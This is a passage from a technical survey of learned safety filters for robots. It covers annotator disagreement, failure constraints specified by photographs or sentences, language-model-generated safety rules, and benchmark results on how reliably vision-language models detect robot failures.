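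The rice bottle has a different problem, which they call a *prediction gap*. Spilled rice is easy to see, so the ordinary camera removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether a spill had happened. But the bottle is opaque, so the camera can't show whether it is full. For over half of the movements that caused a spill, the world model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. Lowering the alarm threshold limited spills to 14% of trials with a full bottle, but stopped the robot from tilting the bottle in 82% of trials with an empty one. With a touch sensor, the spill rate was the same, and the robot stopped in only 40% of the empty-bottle trials.

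Mootz and colleagues measure more generally how ambiguity can make a filter refuse safe actions. They sort similar latent states and actions into groups and consider a filter that must make one decision for each group. To accept none of the recorded failures, this filter must refuse every safe action that shares a group with one. In their maze, it would have to refuse 96–97% of safe actions with the world model's own latent state, but only 44–46% with the separate encoder trained on safety labels. Real filters refused far fewer because a trained classifier can distinguish cases within a group. The percentages also depend on the size of the groups.

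They also prove that a second encoder can recover details the first one discarded, such as the block in the maze, but not details missing from the observation, such as the temperature of a pan that looks the same hot or cold.

### When annotators disagree

*RoboGaze* (2026) measures how often trained people agree about failures in robot videos. Two annotators independently labelled each of its 914 clips, which come from video generators, after four hours of training and a practice round. Their Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$) on whether a clip contained any failure was 0.74, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the final labels, 77% of clips contain a failure. If both annotators found failures at about that rate, a kappa of 0.74 means they disagreed on roughly one clip in eleven.

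They agreed less on when a failure happened. The time spans they marked for the same failure had an average overlap of 0.61, which is the time both marked divided by the time either marked. Two spans of two seconds that start half a second apart would have an overlap of 0.60. Agreement was also lower for longer clips. Kappa was 0.77 and the overlap was 0.64 for clips of up to 15 seconds, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for clips longer than 80 seconds.

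These numbers give only a rough idea of how much people would agree about spills, because generated videos contain failures that no real robot has, such as a hand passing through a cup, and the annotators weren't judging safety. The annotations don't show whether two people would agree more about candy on a table.

In *RoboGaze*, a senior annotator resolves disagreements, and two spans that overlap by at least 0.6 become one span covering both, so the combined failure starts at the earlier of the two start times. The earlier start makes a safety filter too cautious if the robot could still have avoided the failure at that point, and is harmless otherwise. Some label types also let annotators record that the frames are inconclusive, so they don't have to guess.

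If nobody resolves the disagreements, the classifier's loss function does. Suppose $n_f$ labels call a particular frame a failure and $n_s$ call it safe, while the whole dataset has $N_{\text{fail}}$ failure labels and $N_{\text{safe}}$ safe ones. The hinge loss from the candy experiment averages the two kinds of label separately, so this frame contributes

$$\frac{n_f}{N_{\text{fail}}}\,\text{ReLU}(\delta + \ell) + \frac{n_s}{N_{\text{safe}}}\,\text{ReLU}(\delta - \ell).$$

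The loss is a straight line between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, so its lowest point is at one end. The best margin is $-\delta$ if $n_f/N_{\text{fail}}$ is larger than $n_s/N_{\text{safe}}$, and $+\delta$ if it is smaller. So the frame counts as a failure when its share of failure labels is higher than the dataset's overall share.

If 10% of all labels are failures, a frame that two of ten annotators call a failure gets a negative margin. If someone then adds recordings of other spills until 30% of labels are failures, the same frame gets a positive margin, even though its own labels haven't changed. A classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which weights every label equally, would learn a failure probability of about 0.2 for this frame in both cases. The designer could then choose how high that probability must be for a frame to count as a failure.

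## Can a user specify a failure with a picture or a sentence?

Annotators may disagree about a spill because they have different standards, and a filter trained on their pooled labels applies one standard to everyone. Users also change their minds. Someone may want a robot to keep crumbs out of one corner of a table today and sweep them into that corner tomorrow. With the methods described so far, each change requires new labels, a new classifier and a new value function.

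Telling a robot what to avoid doesn't reliably work. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) give two examples in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* using π0.5, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. In one, the robot was told not to hit or grasp any object, but it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. They suspect that the policy's training data contained no such instructions.

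A separate filter can enforce the request, but its margin must then depend on the request $c$ as well as on the state:

$$V(s;c) = \min\Big\{\ell(s;c),\ \max_a V(f(s,a);c)\Big\}.$$

The backup is the same as before. The designs differ in how they turn $c$ into a number and in whether the filter computes $V$ before or after the user makes the request. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses a photograph of the state to avoid. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) use a sentence and a map. Tabbara and colleagues feed the sentence directly into the critic.

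| Design | What turns the request into a margin | When the value is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Similarity between the current latent state and the user's image | Before the request, for many possible images |
| Santos and colleagues | Boxes that a detector draws around the things the sentence names | After the request, on a grid |
| Feng and colleagues | A form that a language model fills in, with a formula for each kind of rule | After the request, by sampling short futures |
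| Tabbara and colleagues | Distances in a simulator, during training only | Before the request, for a family of sentences |

### A photograph of the state to avoid

Agrawal and colleagues encode the user's photograph as a latent state $z_c$. A small network $P$, the *projector*, then maps both $z_c$ and the current latent state $z$ to vectors that they can compare by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. With the threshold moved inside, the margin is

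$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\,\text{sim}\big(P(z), P(z_c)\big) - \delta.$$

The projector is needed because a photograph doesn't show which part of the scene the user objects to. A picture of chocolates in a corner also shows the arm's position and the lighting, and the world model's latent states reflect all of these. For a simulated car, the projector was trained so that the similarity of two images matched $1 - d^2/\sqrt{2}$ (and never fell below −1), where $d$ is the distance in metres between the two car positions. At 0.5 metres the similarity is 0.82, so $\delta$ should be about −0.82 if the user wants the car to stay at least that far away. The margin is then 0.53 at one metre and −0.15 at 0.2 metres.

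They choose $\delta$ by conformal calibration on held-out pairs of images labelled as similar, which limits how many such pairs the threshold misses.

Reinforcement learning then runs the discounted backup inside the world model, each time with a constraint image drawn at random from the recordings. One critic thus learns the values for thousands of possible failures. The threshold can stay out of this training altogether. If every margin and every next value falls by $\delta$, the backup returns

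$$(1-\gamma)(\ell-\delta) + \gamma\Big(\min\big\{\ell,\ \max_a V\big\} - \delta\Big) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell + \gamma\min\big\{\ell,\ \max_a V\big\} - \delta,$$

so the value falls by exactly $\delta$ too. The filter can learn the value of the plain similarity once and compare it with $\delta$ when it runs. A user who wants more clearance changes one number, and nobody has to retrain anything.

They tested the car's filter on 50 constraint images, using a grid solver for the true unsafe sets. They also rolled out the fallback policy from 250 starting states where the car could stay safe. The fixed filters in the first two rows faced only an obstacle in the middle of the area:

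| Filter | Unsafe states passed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe | Runs kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no classifier, one fixed failure | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
| Similarity, one fixed failure | 8.0% | 2.8% | 90.4% |
| Similarity, any constraint image | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| Similarity without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |

The adaptable filter and the similarity filter with a fixed failure both missed twice as many unsafe states as the yes/no classifier. The extra errors therefore seem to come from using similarity as a margin, and handling many constraints with one critic added almost none.

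Recalibrating also changed the clearance as intended. For radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. Although each average exceeds its radius, the car still entered the failure set in 8% to 12% of runs.

The projector works well for the margin but poorly for the critic and the fallback policy. When Agrawal and colleagues also gave its output to those two in place of the full latent states, only 50.4% of runs stayed safe. The projector had learned to keep the car's position and discard its heading, which the critic needs to predict a collision.

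A real arm that sweeps chocolates with a brush replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards forbidden regions shown in constraint images. The chocolates were inside those regions less than 2% of the time. When a constraint image showed a spot between two of the three fixed regions used to train three ordinary latent filters, the adaptable filter detected the danger, but none of the ordinary filters did.

Users can still specify only a narrow range of failures. The image has to come from the world model's training data, and the projector fixes in advance which differences between images count. For the arm, the projector was trained using the objects' pixel positions in 300 labelled trajectories, so a photograph of a toppled cup would rule out any cup in that position, toppled or not. Each photograph also specifies only one place, so a user who wants no spill anywhere on the table would need many photographs.

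### From a sentence to a region on the map

A user can mark a whole rug as a failure region with a sentence such as "avoid the rug." Santos and colleagues pass the sentence to OWLv2, a detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around whatever matches it in the camera image. A depth camera measures the distance to the pixels in each box, so the robot can project the boxes onto its floor map and add them to the failure set.

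The value function then has to change while the robot is driving. The robot has only three state variables, so a grid solver can update the value function during the drive, and starting from the old value function instead of $\ell$ saves time. In one test the update took about three seconds.

This shortcut works for adding rules but can fail when a rule is removed. In the first mug example, the values were 4, 3, −1, −1 and −1. If the user forbids state 2, its margin drops to −1, and one backup from the old values correctly lowers state 2 to −1 and leaves state 1 at 4. If the user later lifts the rule, the margin of state 2 returns to 3 but its value stays at −1, which is another of the wrong solutions that the undiscounted backup allows. To lift a rule, the solver has to start again from $\ell$ or use a discount. Santos and colleagues only add regions, so the problem doesn't arise in their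 tests.

They tried the method in a simulated home gym, in a simulated hallway with an expensive rug, and on a real robot facing an area marked off with caution tape. Of the methods they compared, only theirs respected both the physical obstacles and the user's request in all three settings. A planner that received the same boxes but had no safety value function failed each time. In the gym, it couldn't turn in time and collided. On the real robot, respecting the tape increased the time to reach the goal from about 18 seconds to 26.

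The timing of the request also matters. When the user spoke 12 seconds into the gym run, the robot was already too close to avoid the mat completely. The filter could only move the robot out of the forbidden area as quickly as possible.

A box is often much bigger than the object inside it, so Feng and colleagues use two segmentation networks instead of a box detector. One finds roughly which pixels match the phrase, and the other draws accurate outlines without identifying the objects. They keep the outlines that overlap the matching pixels. For a fair comparison, they also ran the box detector with their own filter. When the instruction was to avoid an object or area, oversized regions kept the robot from reaching its goal in 45% of runs with boxes and 5% with outlines.

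### Rules that aren't regions

Boxes and outlines can express only "don't go there". To cover more kinds of request, Feng and colleagues have GPT-4o, a language model, fill in a short form with the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance and limits on speed and turning. Each type has its own margin formula:

| Instruction | Margin before subtracting the buffer |
|---|---|
| "Avoid the swimming pool" | Distance to the pool |
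| A general speed limit | The smaller of (speed limit − speed) and (turning limit − turning rate) |
| "Be extra careful near stairs" | The larger of the two margins above, with stairs in place of the pool |

The last formula takes the larger margin because the robot is safe if it is away from the stairs or moving slowly. As published, it subtracts the buffer from the result, which mixes metres with metres per second. A buffer of 0.3 metres would also reduce a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second to 0.2. Subtracting the buffer from the distance alone would fix this.

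The filter estimates the value function $V$ as the robot runs instead of computing it in advance. At every control step, it samples 50 action sequences, refines them over two rounds, scores each by its worst margin, and uses the best score as $V$. A new rule therefore takes effect as soon as the robot has located the object. Sampling can miss an escape route, and the short horizon can leave out a later failure. Feng and colleagues accept these limitations because their robot can brake to a stop within a few steps. The yanked candy bag has no equivalent of braking, so the same filter would need a much longer horizon and a model of the candy.

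They ran each instruction five times in simulation, with perfect position estimates and noise-free sensors:

| Kind of instruction | Runs | Followed the instruction | Also reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath an object | 25 | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a certain distance | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Move slowly near something | 30 | 93% | 90% |
| Two rules at once | 15 | 93% | 73% |
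| Vague, such as "fruits can fall from the trees" | 10 | 100% | 60% |

The vague instructions made the robot finish less often but didn't lead to violations, although ten runs are too few to rule them out.

The form also limits what a user can request. "Be quiet around the bed" has to be entered as a distance or a speed limit, so a robot can comply by passing the bed slowly, even if it rattles. The form has no field for "Don't spill the candy."

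### Combining two requests

When several rules apply, both map-based designs take the smallest margin first and compute the value afterwards. The reverse order is cheaper, because it can reuse a value function for each rule, but it can declare a doomed state safe. Suppose a robot is sliding towards two objects and has time to swerve left or right. Swerving left misses the laptop but hits the vase, and swerving right does the opposite. The robot can avoid either object, so both values are positive, but it can't avoid both. In general,

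$$V_{1\text{ and }2}(s) \ \le\ \min\{V_1(s),\ V_2(s)\},$$

because the left side needs one policy that satisfies both rules, while the right side may use a different policy for each. The same problem affects a user who gives Agrawal and colleagues' filter two photographs and takes the smaller of the two values.

### Rules that a language model proposes

Few users would think to tell a robot not to carry a cup of water over a laptop. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write such rules before the arm moves. For each object in the scene, the model lists which positions relative to it are unsafe for the item in the gripper, and indicates whether the arm should approach the object with caution. It also indicates whether the arm may rotate the item. For a cup of water and a laptop, the output is "above", "caution" and "constrained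 rotation".

A program turns each unsafe position into a barrier function. For "above", it copies the laptop's measured 3D points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth, box-like surface around both sets of points. The function is negative inside that surface. A raw margin like this made a poor barrier function for the race car, but it is more defensible here because, in the arm's model, the controller sets joint velocities directly, so the arm can stop at once.

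Caution lowers the limit on how fast the arm may approach the surface. The barrier value $h$ can normally fall at a rate of up to $h^2$, but with caution the limit is $h^2/4$. At $h = 0.4$, the limit drops from 0.16 to 0.04 per second. The rotation rule is weaker than the other two because it enters the filter as a penalty that other terms can outweigh, so the filter doesn't guarantee that the cup stays upright.

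Brunke and colleagues compared the model's written rules with a reference list of more than 50 rules. When one prompt asked for all the rules in a scene, the model found 78% of the reference rules, but only 29% of the rules it wrote were on the list. With a separate prompt for each question, it found 99%, and 60% of its rules were on the list. The other 40% restricted the arm unnecessarily. These results may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well on a validation set.

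In 40 remotely controlled runs with the filter, the arm never violated a rule. With a filter that accounted only for collisions, the arm spent 65% of its time in violation when it carried water around a stack of books. These tests counted only violations of the rules that the language model had written, so they show that the filter enforces those rules but don't test for hazards the model left out.

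Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, let the model name hazards in general terms, such as "near human" or "high temperature". An object detector describes in words what is near a position $x$, and a text-embedding model turns both the description and the hazard into vectors. For hazard $\phi$, the margin (with the sign converted) is

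$$\ell_\phi(x) = d\big(E(\text{what is near } x),\, E(\phi)\big) - \Delta_\phi,$$

where $E$ gives the vector and $d$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity. They set $\Delta_\phi$ so that only a small share of descriptions known to be safe fall below zero. The calibration therefore limits false alarms, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' version limits missed failures. With this margin, a walking robot on a building site could treat a ladder as harmless and a person on a ladder as a hazard, without having seen an accident.

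The margin's accuracy depends heavily on the embedding model. Of the three models reported for each dataset, a different one was best each time, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 for descriptions of boat scenes, 0.90 for road scenes and 0.90 for the walking robot. On the robot's data, the other two embedding models scored 0.73 and 0.66, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.87 when asked directly. A user would need labelled hazards to know which embedding model to trust.

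Speed is a clearer advantage. On a real drone, checking a description took about 0.01 seconds, while getting a list of hazards from a model took 4 to 16 seconds, so the drone gets the list during normal flight.

A vision-language model also marks possible landing spots in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs, and the drone stores their positions. When an alarm sounds, a planner looks for a path that reaches one of these spots and stays there, while keeping the worst hazard along the way as small as possible. This is a reach-avoid problem in which models supplied both the target and the failure margin. If the planner finds no safe path, it tries another spot. This check is necessary because the model sometimes proposed landing near people or cars. Ganai and colleagues note that their hazard regions have a fixed radius and don't move, which suits a burning roof better than a passing car.

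### Giving the sentence to the critic

The language-based designs so far need an explicit margin while the robot is running, but the design by Tabbara and colleagues needs one only in training. Its critic takes its input from the vision-language part of π0.5, which jointly processes two camera views, the sentence stating the rule, and the position, orientation and opening of the robot's gripper. This produces 968 vectors, which are averaged into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. The critic uses that average to estimate the safety value of an action under the rule.

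The training margin came from the simulator's exact state. For "avoid the wine bottle", it was the smallest distance between the bottle and any part of the arm or the object it held, minus a small threshold. The researchers didn't use vision-language models for labelling because the eleven they tested weren't reliable enough. The experiments therefore test whether a critic can connect words to a failure set already measured correctly, not whether a model can work out the failure set from the words. Training the same critic to avoid spills would still require a margin for spills.

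They used three kinds of task, with 50 scenes each. In the grab task, the arm moves a block to a goal while avoiding one or two of three objects: a milk box, a wine bottle and a book. In the wiping task, it cleans a patch of dirt among the same objects. In the stacking task, with three or four blocks, the sentence names the block to grasp next, and the unfiltered controller always reaches for the nearest one, which is never the right one at the start. One version of the filter used cameras and the sentence. Another received the exact positions of all objects and a code for the rule, so it needed neither vision nor language:

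| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter with exact state | Filter with cameras and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab | Collisions with forbidden objects | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Grab | Task success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wipe | Collisions with forbidden objects | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wipe | Dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks | Correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stack three blocks | Finished stack | 0% | 48% | 52% |
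| Stack four blocks | Correct order | 0% | 94% | 64% |
| Stack four blocks | Finished stack | 0% | 14% | 0% |

In the grab task, the camera-based filter prevented 15 of 38 collisions, but the arm failed to deliver the block in 30 scenes where it would have succeeded without the filter. In the wiping task, the filter prevented only 6 of 42 collisions, which could be due to chance, and the robot removed almost no dirt.

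The use of language can't explain most of these collisions, because in the grab task the arm collided just as often when the filter had exact information. Recordings show the controller following its fixed plan and pushing the arm back towards the obstacle each time the filter moves it away. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other. Cameras also caused errors, mainly because an image without depth doesn't show whether the arm is touching an object or passing in front of it.

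For comparison, Tabbara and colleagues trained a separate filter for each object. With cameras, the robot collided more often using these than using the shared filter in the grab task (56%) and less often in the wiping task (58%). A single critic for all the sentences was therefore about as good as several specialised ones.

A filter that avoided every object would also reduce collisions, so they checked whether the sentence made a difference. Each scene had two objects, and the sentence named only the forbidden one. The controller drove the arm towards the forbidden object in one run and towards the other object in another. In the grab task, the robot touched the other object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. In the wiping task, the figures were 56% and 38%. The filter distinguished the two objects clearly in the grab task and less clearly in the wiping task.

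With objects absent from the critic's training (a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box), most of the distinction between forbidden and unmentioned objects disappeared. In the grab task, collisions with the forbidden object doubled to 52%, while contact with the unmentioned one fell to 60%. If these figures again come from 50 scenes, the eight-point gap could easily be chance. The grab task is therefore weak evidence that the filter could match the new names to objects at all, although Tabbara and colleagues describe the results as partial transfer.

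As tested, the filter is also too slow for a real arm. It took about 220 milliseconds to choose the safe action closest to the controller's proposal, while the control loop allows 50, so the simulator was paused during the computation. Using the fallback action directly takes 43 milliseconds and gave similar collision rates in the camera-based tests, but it reduced the share of finished three-block stacks from 52% to 33%.

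### When the instruction doesn't fit the scene

One of the stacking tests replaced the two movable cubes with cylinders in new colours but kept the old wording, so the sentence might refer to the yellow cube when the scene contained only a yellow cylinder. The robot still took the blocks in the intended order in 64% of runs, compared with 72% when the sentence used the word "cylinder". Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the filter can fall back on colour when the shape is missing.

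The filter could instead have learned to pick the farther block without using the sentence, because each scene has two movable blocks and the nearer one is always the wrong one at the start. A test in which the named block is sometimes the nearer one would show whether this happened. The score also assumes that the user meant the yellow cylinder. A user who has just put the yellow cube away and doesn't want the robot to touch anything else would count the same behaviour as a failure.

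The right response to a missing object depends on the kind of rule. If the user says "avoid the wine bottle" and there is no bottle, the failure set is empty and the robot can carry on. But in the stacking task, "grasp the yellow cube" makes every state in which the gripper is far from that cube a failure. If the cube is missing, every state is a failure and no action is acceptable.

None of the designs fully handles a request that makes no sense. Agrawal and colleagues' filter computes a similarity for any photograph, and Tabbara and colleagues' critic outputs a value for any sentence, so neither flags such a request. A detector returns no box when the object is missing, but also when it overlooks an object that is present. In the second case, the robot drives on as if the user had said nothing.

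Vague wording can also change the size of the failure set. In Santos and colleagues' home gym tests, "floormat and weights" produced a region 0.83 times the true area, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true area, covering most of the room. In the hallway, all four descriptions of the rug gave about the right area. Vagueness tended to make the robot too cautious, but the most precise description of the gym equipment left part of the forbidden area open.

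Feng and colleagues prompt their language model to return a clarifying question when an instruction is ambiguous. In 60 queries, it filled in the form correctly 52 times and returned a question the other eight times. This catches unclear wording, but the model receives only the instruction, so it can't detect that an object it mentions is missing from the room.

*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter interface for robot arms. A language model can act only by filling in predefined commands that refer to objects by name, and a program rejects malformed or unsupported commands before they reach the motion planner. Rejecting a task is a safe default because the arm then does nothing. But if the program rejects a safety request such as "keep the cup away from Grandma's letters" because it doesn't recognise the letters, the task continues without the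 rule. To prevent this, the robot would have to pause and ask the user before moving the cup.

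## How reliably do vision-language models judge robot failure?

A filter that accepts any sentence as a rule needs failure labels for rules that nobody has labelled. A vision-language model could supply them. We would show it a camera image and the rule, ask whether the image shows a failure, and give the state a negative margin if the answer is yes. Tabbara and colleagues decided against this for their filter because the models they tested made too many mistakes.

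How often a model is wrong depends on the question. Researchers have tested three, and it is easy to quote the score for one as if it answered another:

| Question | What the model sees | What the answer could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Did the finished attempt succeed? | A whole recording | One label for the recording |
| Is this frame a failure? | A single moment | The sign of the margin ℓ |
| Is a failure coming? | Recent frames, before anything has gone wrong | The sign of the value V |

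The safety Bellman backup needs answers about single frames, but most of the evidence is about finished attempts.

### Did the finished attempt succeed?

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) is the broadest test. It collects 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated, and keeps each source's success or failure labels. Three quarters of the failures were accidental. Researchers staged most of the rest or created them by editing recordings.

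Thirteen detectors received the instruction and the recording, and answered whether the attempt had succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from 2025, did best, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from 2026, scored 0.75, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.69. Guessing scores 0.50, so even the best detector was wrong about one attempt in four. The average also hides large differences between sources:

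| Source of the attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Average of all 13 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with staged mistakes (RoboFAC) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Moving items between bins (PhAIL) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Tabletop tasks on low-cost arms (ArmnetBench) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Many kinds of remotely controlled task (RH20T) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Assembly with tight contact (REASSEMBLE) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

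No detector scored above 0.60 on assembly, where a peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that has gone in. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that detectors do well when the outcome can be judged from which object moved where, and badly when it depends on contact, such as whether the gripper closed on anything. They base this on a look through errors, mostly Gemma's, and did not sort the whole benchmark by type of evidence. The low assembly scores fit their explanation, but could also arise because the task board is unfamiliar to the models. If the explanation is right, candy on a table is easier to recognise as a failure than a slipping grip.

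When the recording was ambiguous, detectors tended to report success. The reasoning Gemma 4 writes before answering shows how this happens. In one kitchen recording, the arm drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, one camera seems to show grapes between the gripper's jaws while two others show them still on the table, and Gemma relies on the first camera. Gemini 3 Flash also missed many failures, recognising only 12 of 30 staged kitchen failures in one run and 17 in another.

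Gemma's mistakes are unlikely to come from answering too quickly, since its reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. This doesn't show that a larger reasoning budget would hurt accuracy, because hard cases probably lead to longer reasoning.

### Special training that doesn't transfer

Five of the 13 detectors had extra training to recognise robot failures, and all five scored below the general models they started from. RoboReward-8B scored 0.62 and its base model 0.68. Guardian almost tied with its base model, at 0.627 and 0.629, but only because its own developers had released two of the sources. Without those two, it scored 0.596 and its base model 0.639.

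A model can have a high published accuracy and still be poor at telling failures from successes. RoboFAC-7B's reported accuracy was 80.6%, but its balanced accuracy on the benchmark was 0.51. On a sample from its home source with equal numbers of failures and successes, it recognised all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. About 80% of the recordings in its original test were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored about 80% there.

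In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) reported 90% accuracy on simulated data for their failure detector. The version trained on simulated data later scored 0.50 on *FailBench*, which covers a wider range of sources. Grislain and colleagues created their failures by pairing successful recordings with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot that lifts the red one. A detector can learn to spot such mismatches without learning what a dropped block looks like. However, theirs also recognised physical mistakes in a second simulator, and after brief extra training it reached 74% on mismatched instructions in real recordings.

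### Cropping and voting

The evidence that a peg is in its hole may occupy only a few dozen pixels in a view of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Flash look at four frames and draw a box around the region that would show whether the task had succeeded. They cropped the fixed camera views to that box and asked the same model for a verdict. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, so the gain is probably real but small. Scores rose by 11 points on one of the simulated sources and fell by 4.5 points on the bin-picking task.

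With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the box worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the crop to the original frame size worked less well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather than magnifying detail. On assembly, cropping raised Gemini's score only from 0.57 to 0.59.

A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best detector alone, but cost about three times as much. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, the vote would be wrong on roughly 18% of attempts. It was wrong on 22%, which suggests that the detectors often fail on the same recordings. On assembly, the vote scored 0.55.

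### Newer models

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested several newer models in October 2026 alongside a judge trained for the purpose. RoboJev takes the instruction and ten frames, plus a final frame from any other camera, and outputs a probability of success. Chen trained it on 52,598 attempts. The general models saw only four frames from the main camera, which puts them at a disadvantage. The table gives balanced accuracy:

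| Judge | SO-101 arm, 268 attempts | Labs and robots absent from RoboJev's training, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's base model, with the same frames | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |

The extra training helped on the arm RoboJev had trained on but made no clear difference elsewhere, much as with the older specialised detectors. Even on that arm, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 96.3% on two tasks that Chen had kept out of the training data, compared with RoboJev's 92.5%.

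General models seem to have improved. The SO-101 attempts come from ArmnetBench, which *FailBench* also uses. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 scored 0.71 and 0.78 on ArmnetBench recordings, while the newer models scored about 92% to 93% on Chen's selection. Part of the gap may come from the choice of recordings, since Navasardyan and colleagues used only the robot policy with the highest success rate, and its failures may look more like successes. The newest models still misjudged more than one in five of the attempts from other labs.

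Some recordings don't show whether the robot succeeded. Chen also had one person label 200 clips from public datasets, and that person couldn't tell for 65 of them. RoboJev, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were right on 93% to 94% of the clear clips, but those figures exclude the 65 unclear ones. A judge that can only answer "success" or "failure" has to guess on those.

RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on the unfamiliar robots, where they were often too low. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate was 15 percentage points, compared with 3 on the familiar arm. A threshold that works in one lab can therefore be wrong in another. *Robometer*'s judge, which saw the full videos, may be an extreme case. It scored a random success above a random failure about 82% of the time, but its balanced accuracy on the unfamiliar robots was just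 59.8%. Much of that error came from where the threshold was set.

Chen warns against treating RoboJev as a safety monitor, however accurate it is on average. Ten frames can easily miss a brief contact or a spill that the robot wipes up before the end.

### The same rule in other words

A judge should give the same verdict when two users phrase the same request differently. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,390 recordings of real robots, with about nine rewordings of each instruction. The researchers discarded any rewording that at least one of three models flagged as changing the meaning. Two of these models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were also among the judges tested. Each judge scored progress from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 counts as failure and 4 or 5 as success. In one example, a judge reversed its verdict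 on the same video when an instruction to pick a radish and then put it in a pink bowl was reworded to begin with "After picking radish".

The rewordings ranged from swapped synonyms to descriptions of the goal in place of the action:

| Judge | Recordings with contradictory verdicts, synonyms | Recordings with contradictory verdicts, action and goal swapped | Single rewordings that flip the verdict, action and goal swapped |
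|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 61% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 31% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% | 5% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3% | 11% | 4% |

A recording counts as contradictory if at least one wording leads to "failure" and another to "success", so testing more wordings would raise the rate. The rate for single rewordings is lower and closer to what one user would experience, but 14% would still be high for a safety rule.

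Jeung and colleagues conclude that training on robot recordings makes judges more consistent. RoboReward-8B may have had an advantage, though, because the recordings come from a benchmark its developers released. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always answered "failure" would be consistent but wrong about every success.

These instructions describe tasks, not hazards, and the general models are from 2025 and early 2026. Chen didn't test how RoboJev responds to rewording. If safety rules have the same problem, rephrasing "avoid the wine bottle" could move the boundary of the failure set even if nothing on the table moved.

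### Why these scores don't give an error rate per frame

An attempt can fail without containing any failure frames. Of the 67 failed bin-picking attempts in *FailBench*, 61 simply ran out of time. An attempt can also succeed even if the robot knocked over a vase on the way. Someone judging a finished attempt can also see how it ended, which a frame from the middle doesn't show.

Even if both tests defined failure in the same way, we couldn't work out either error rate from the other without knowing how the mistakes cluster across recordings. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of safe frames, and each safe recording has 300 frames. If the mistakes are independent, nearly every safe recording contains a false alarm. If they all occur in recordings with one misleading camera angle, as few as 5% of safe recordings contain one.

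Mistakes can also do more harm when they are clustered. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) added random errors to the success detector that triggers a robot's next command. Missed successes did only moderate harm, because the detector was usually right at the next check. The paper cautions that a real detector may repeat the same mistake over many consecutive checks, which could leave the robot stuck on one command for a long time.

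### Is this frame a failure?

In August 2026, Tabbara and colleagues tested how reliably eleven vision-language models judge robot failure, using 500 images from a simulator, half of them failures. Each image combined a view of the scene with one from the robot's wrist, and the prompt named one or two objects to avoid. An image counted as a failure if a forbidden object had toppled or was touching the robot or anything the robot held or pushed.

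| Model | Failures caught | Non-failures passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 0.66 |
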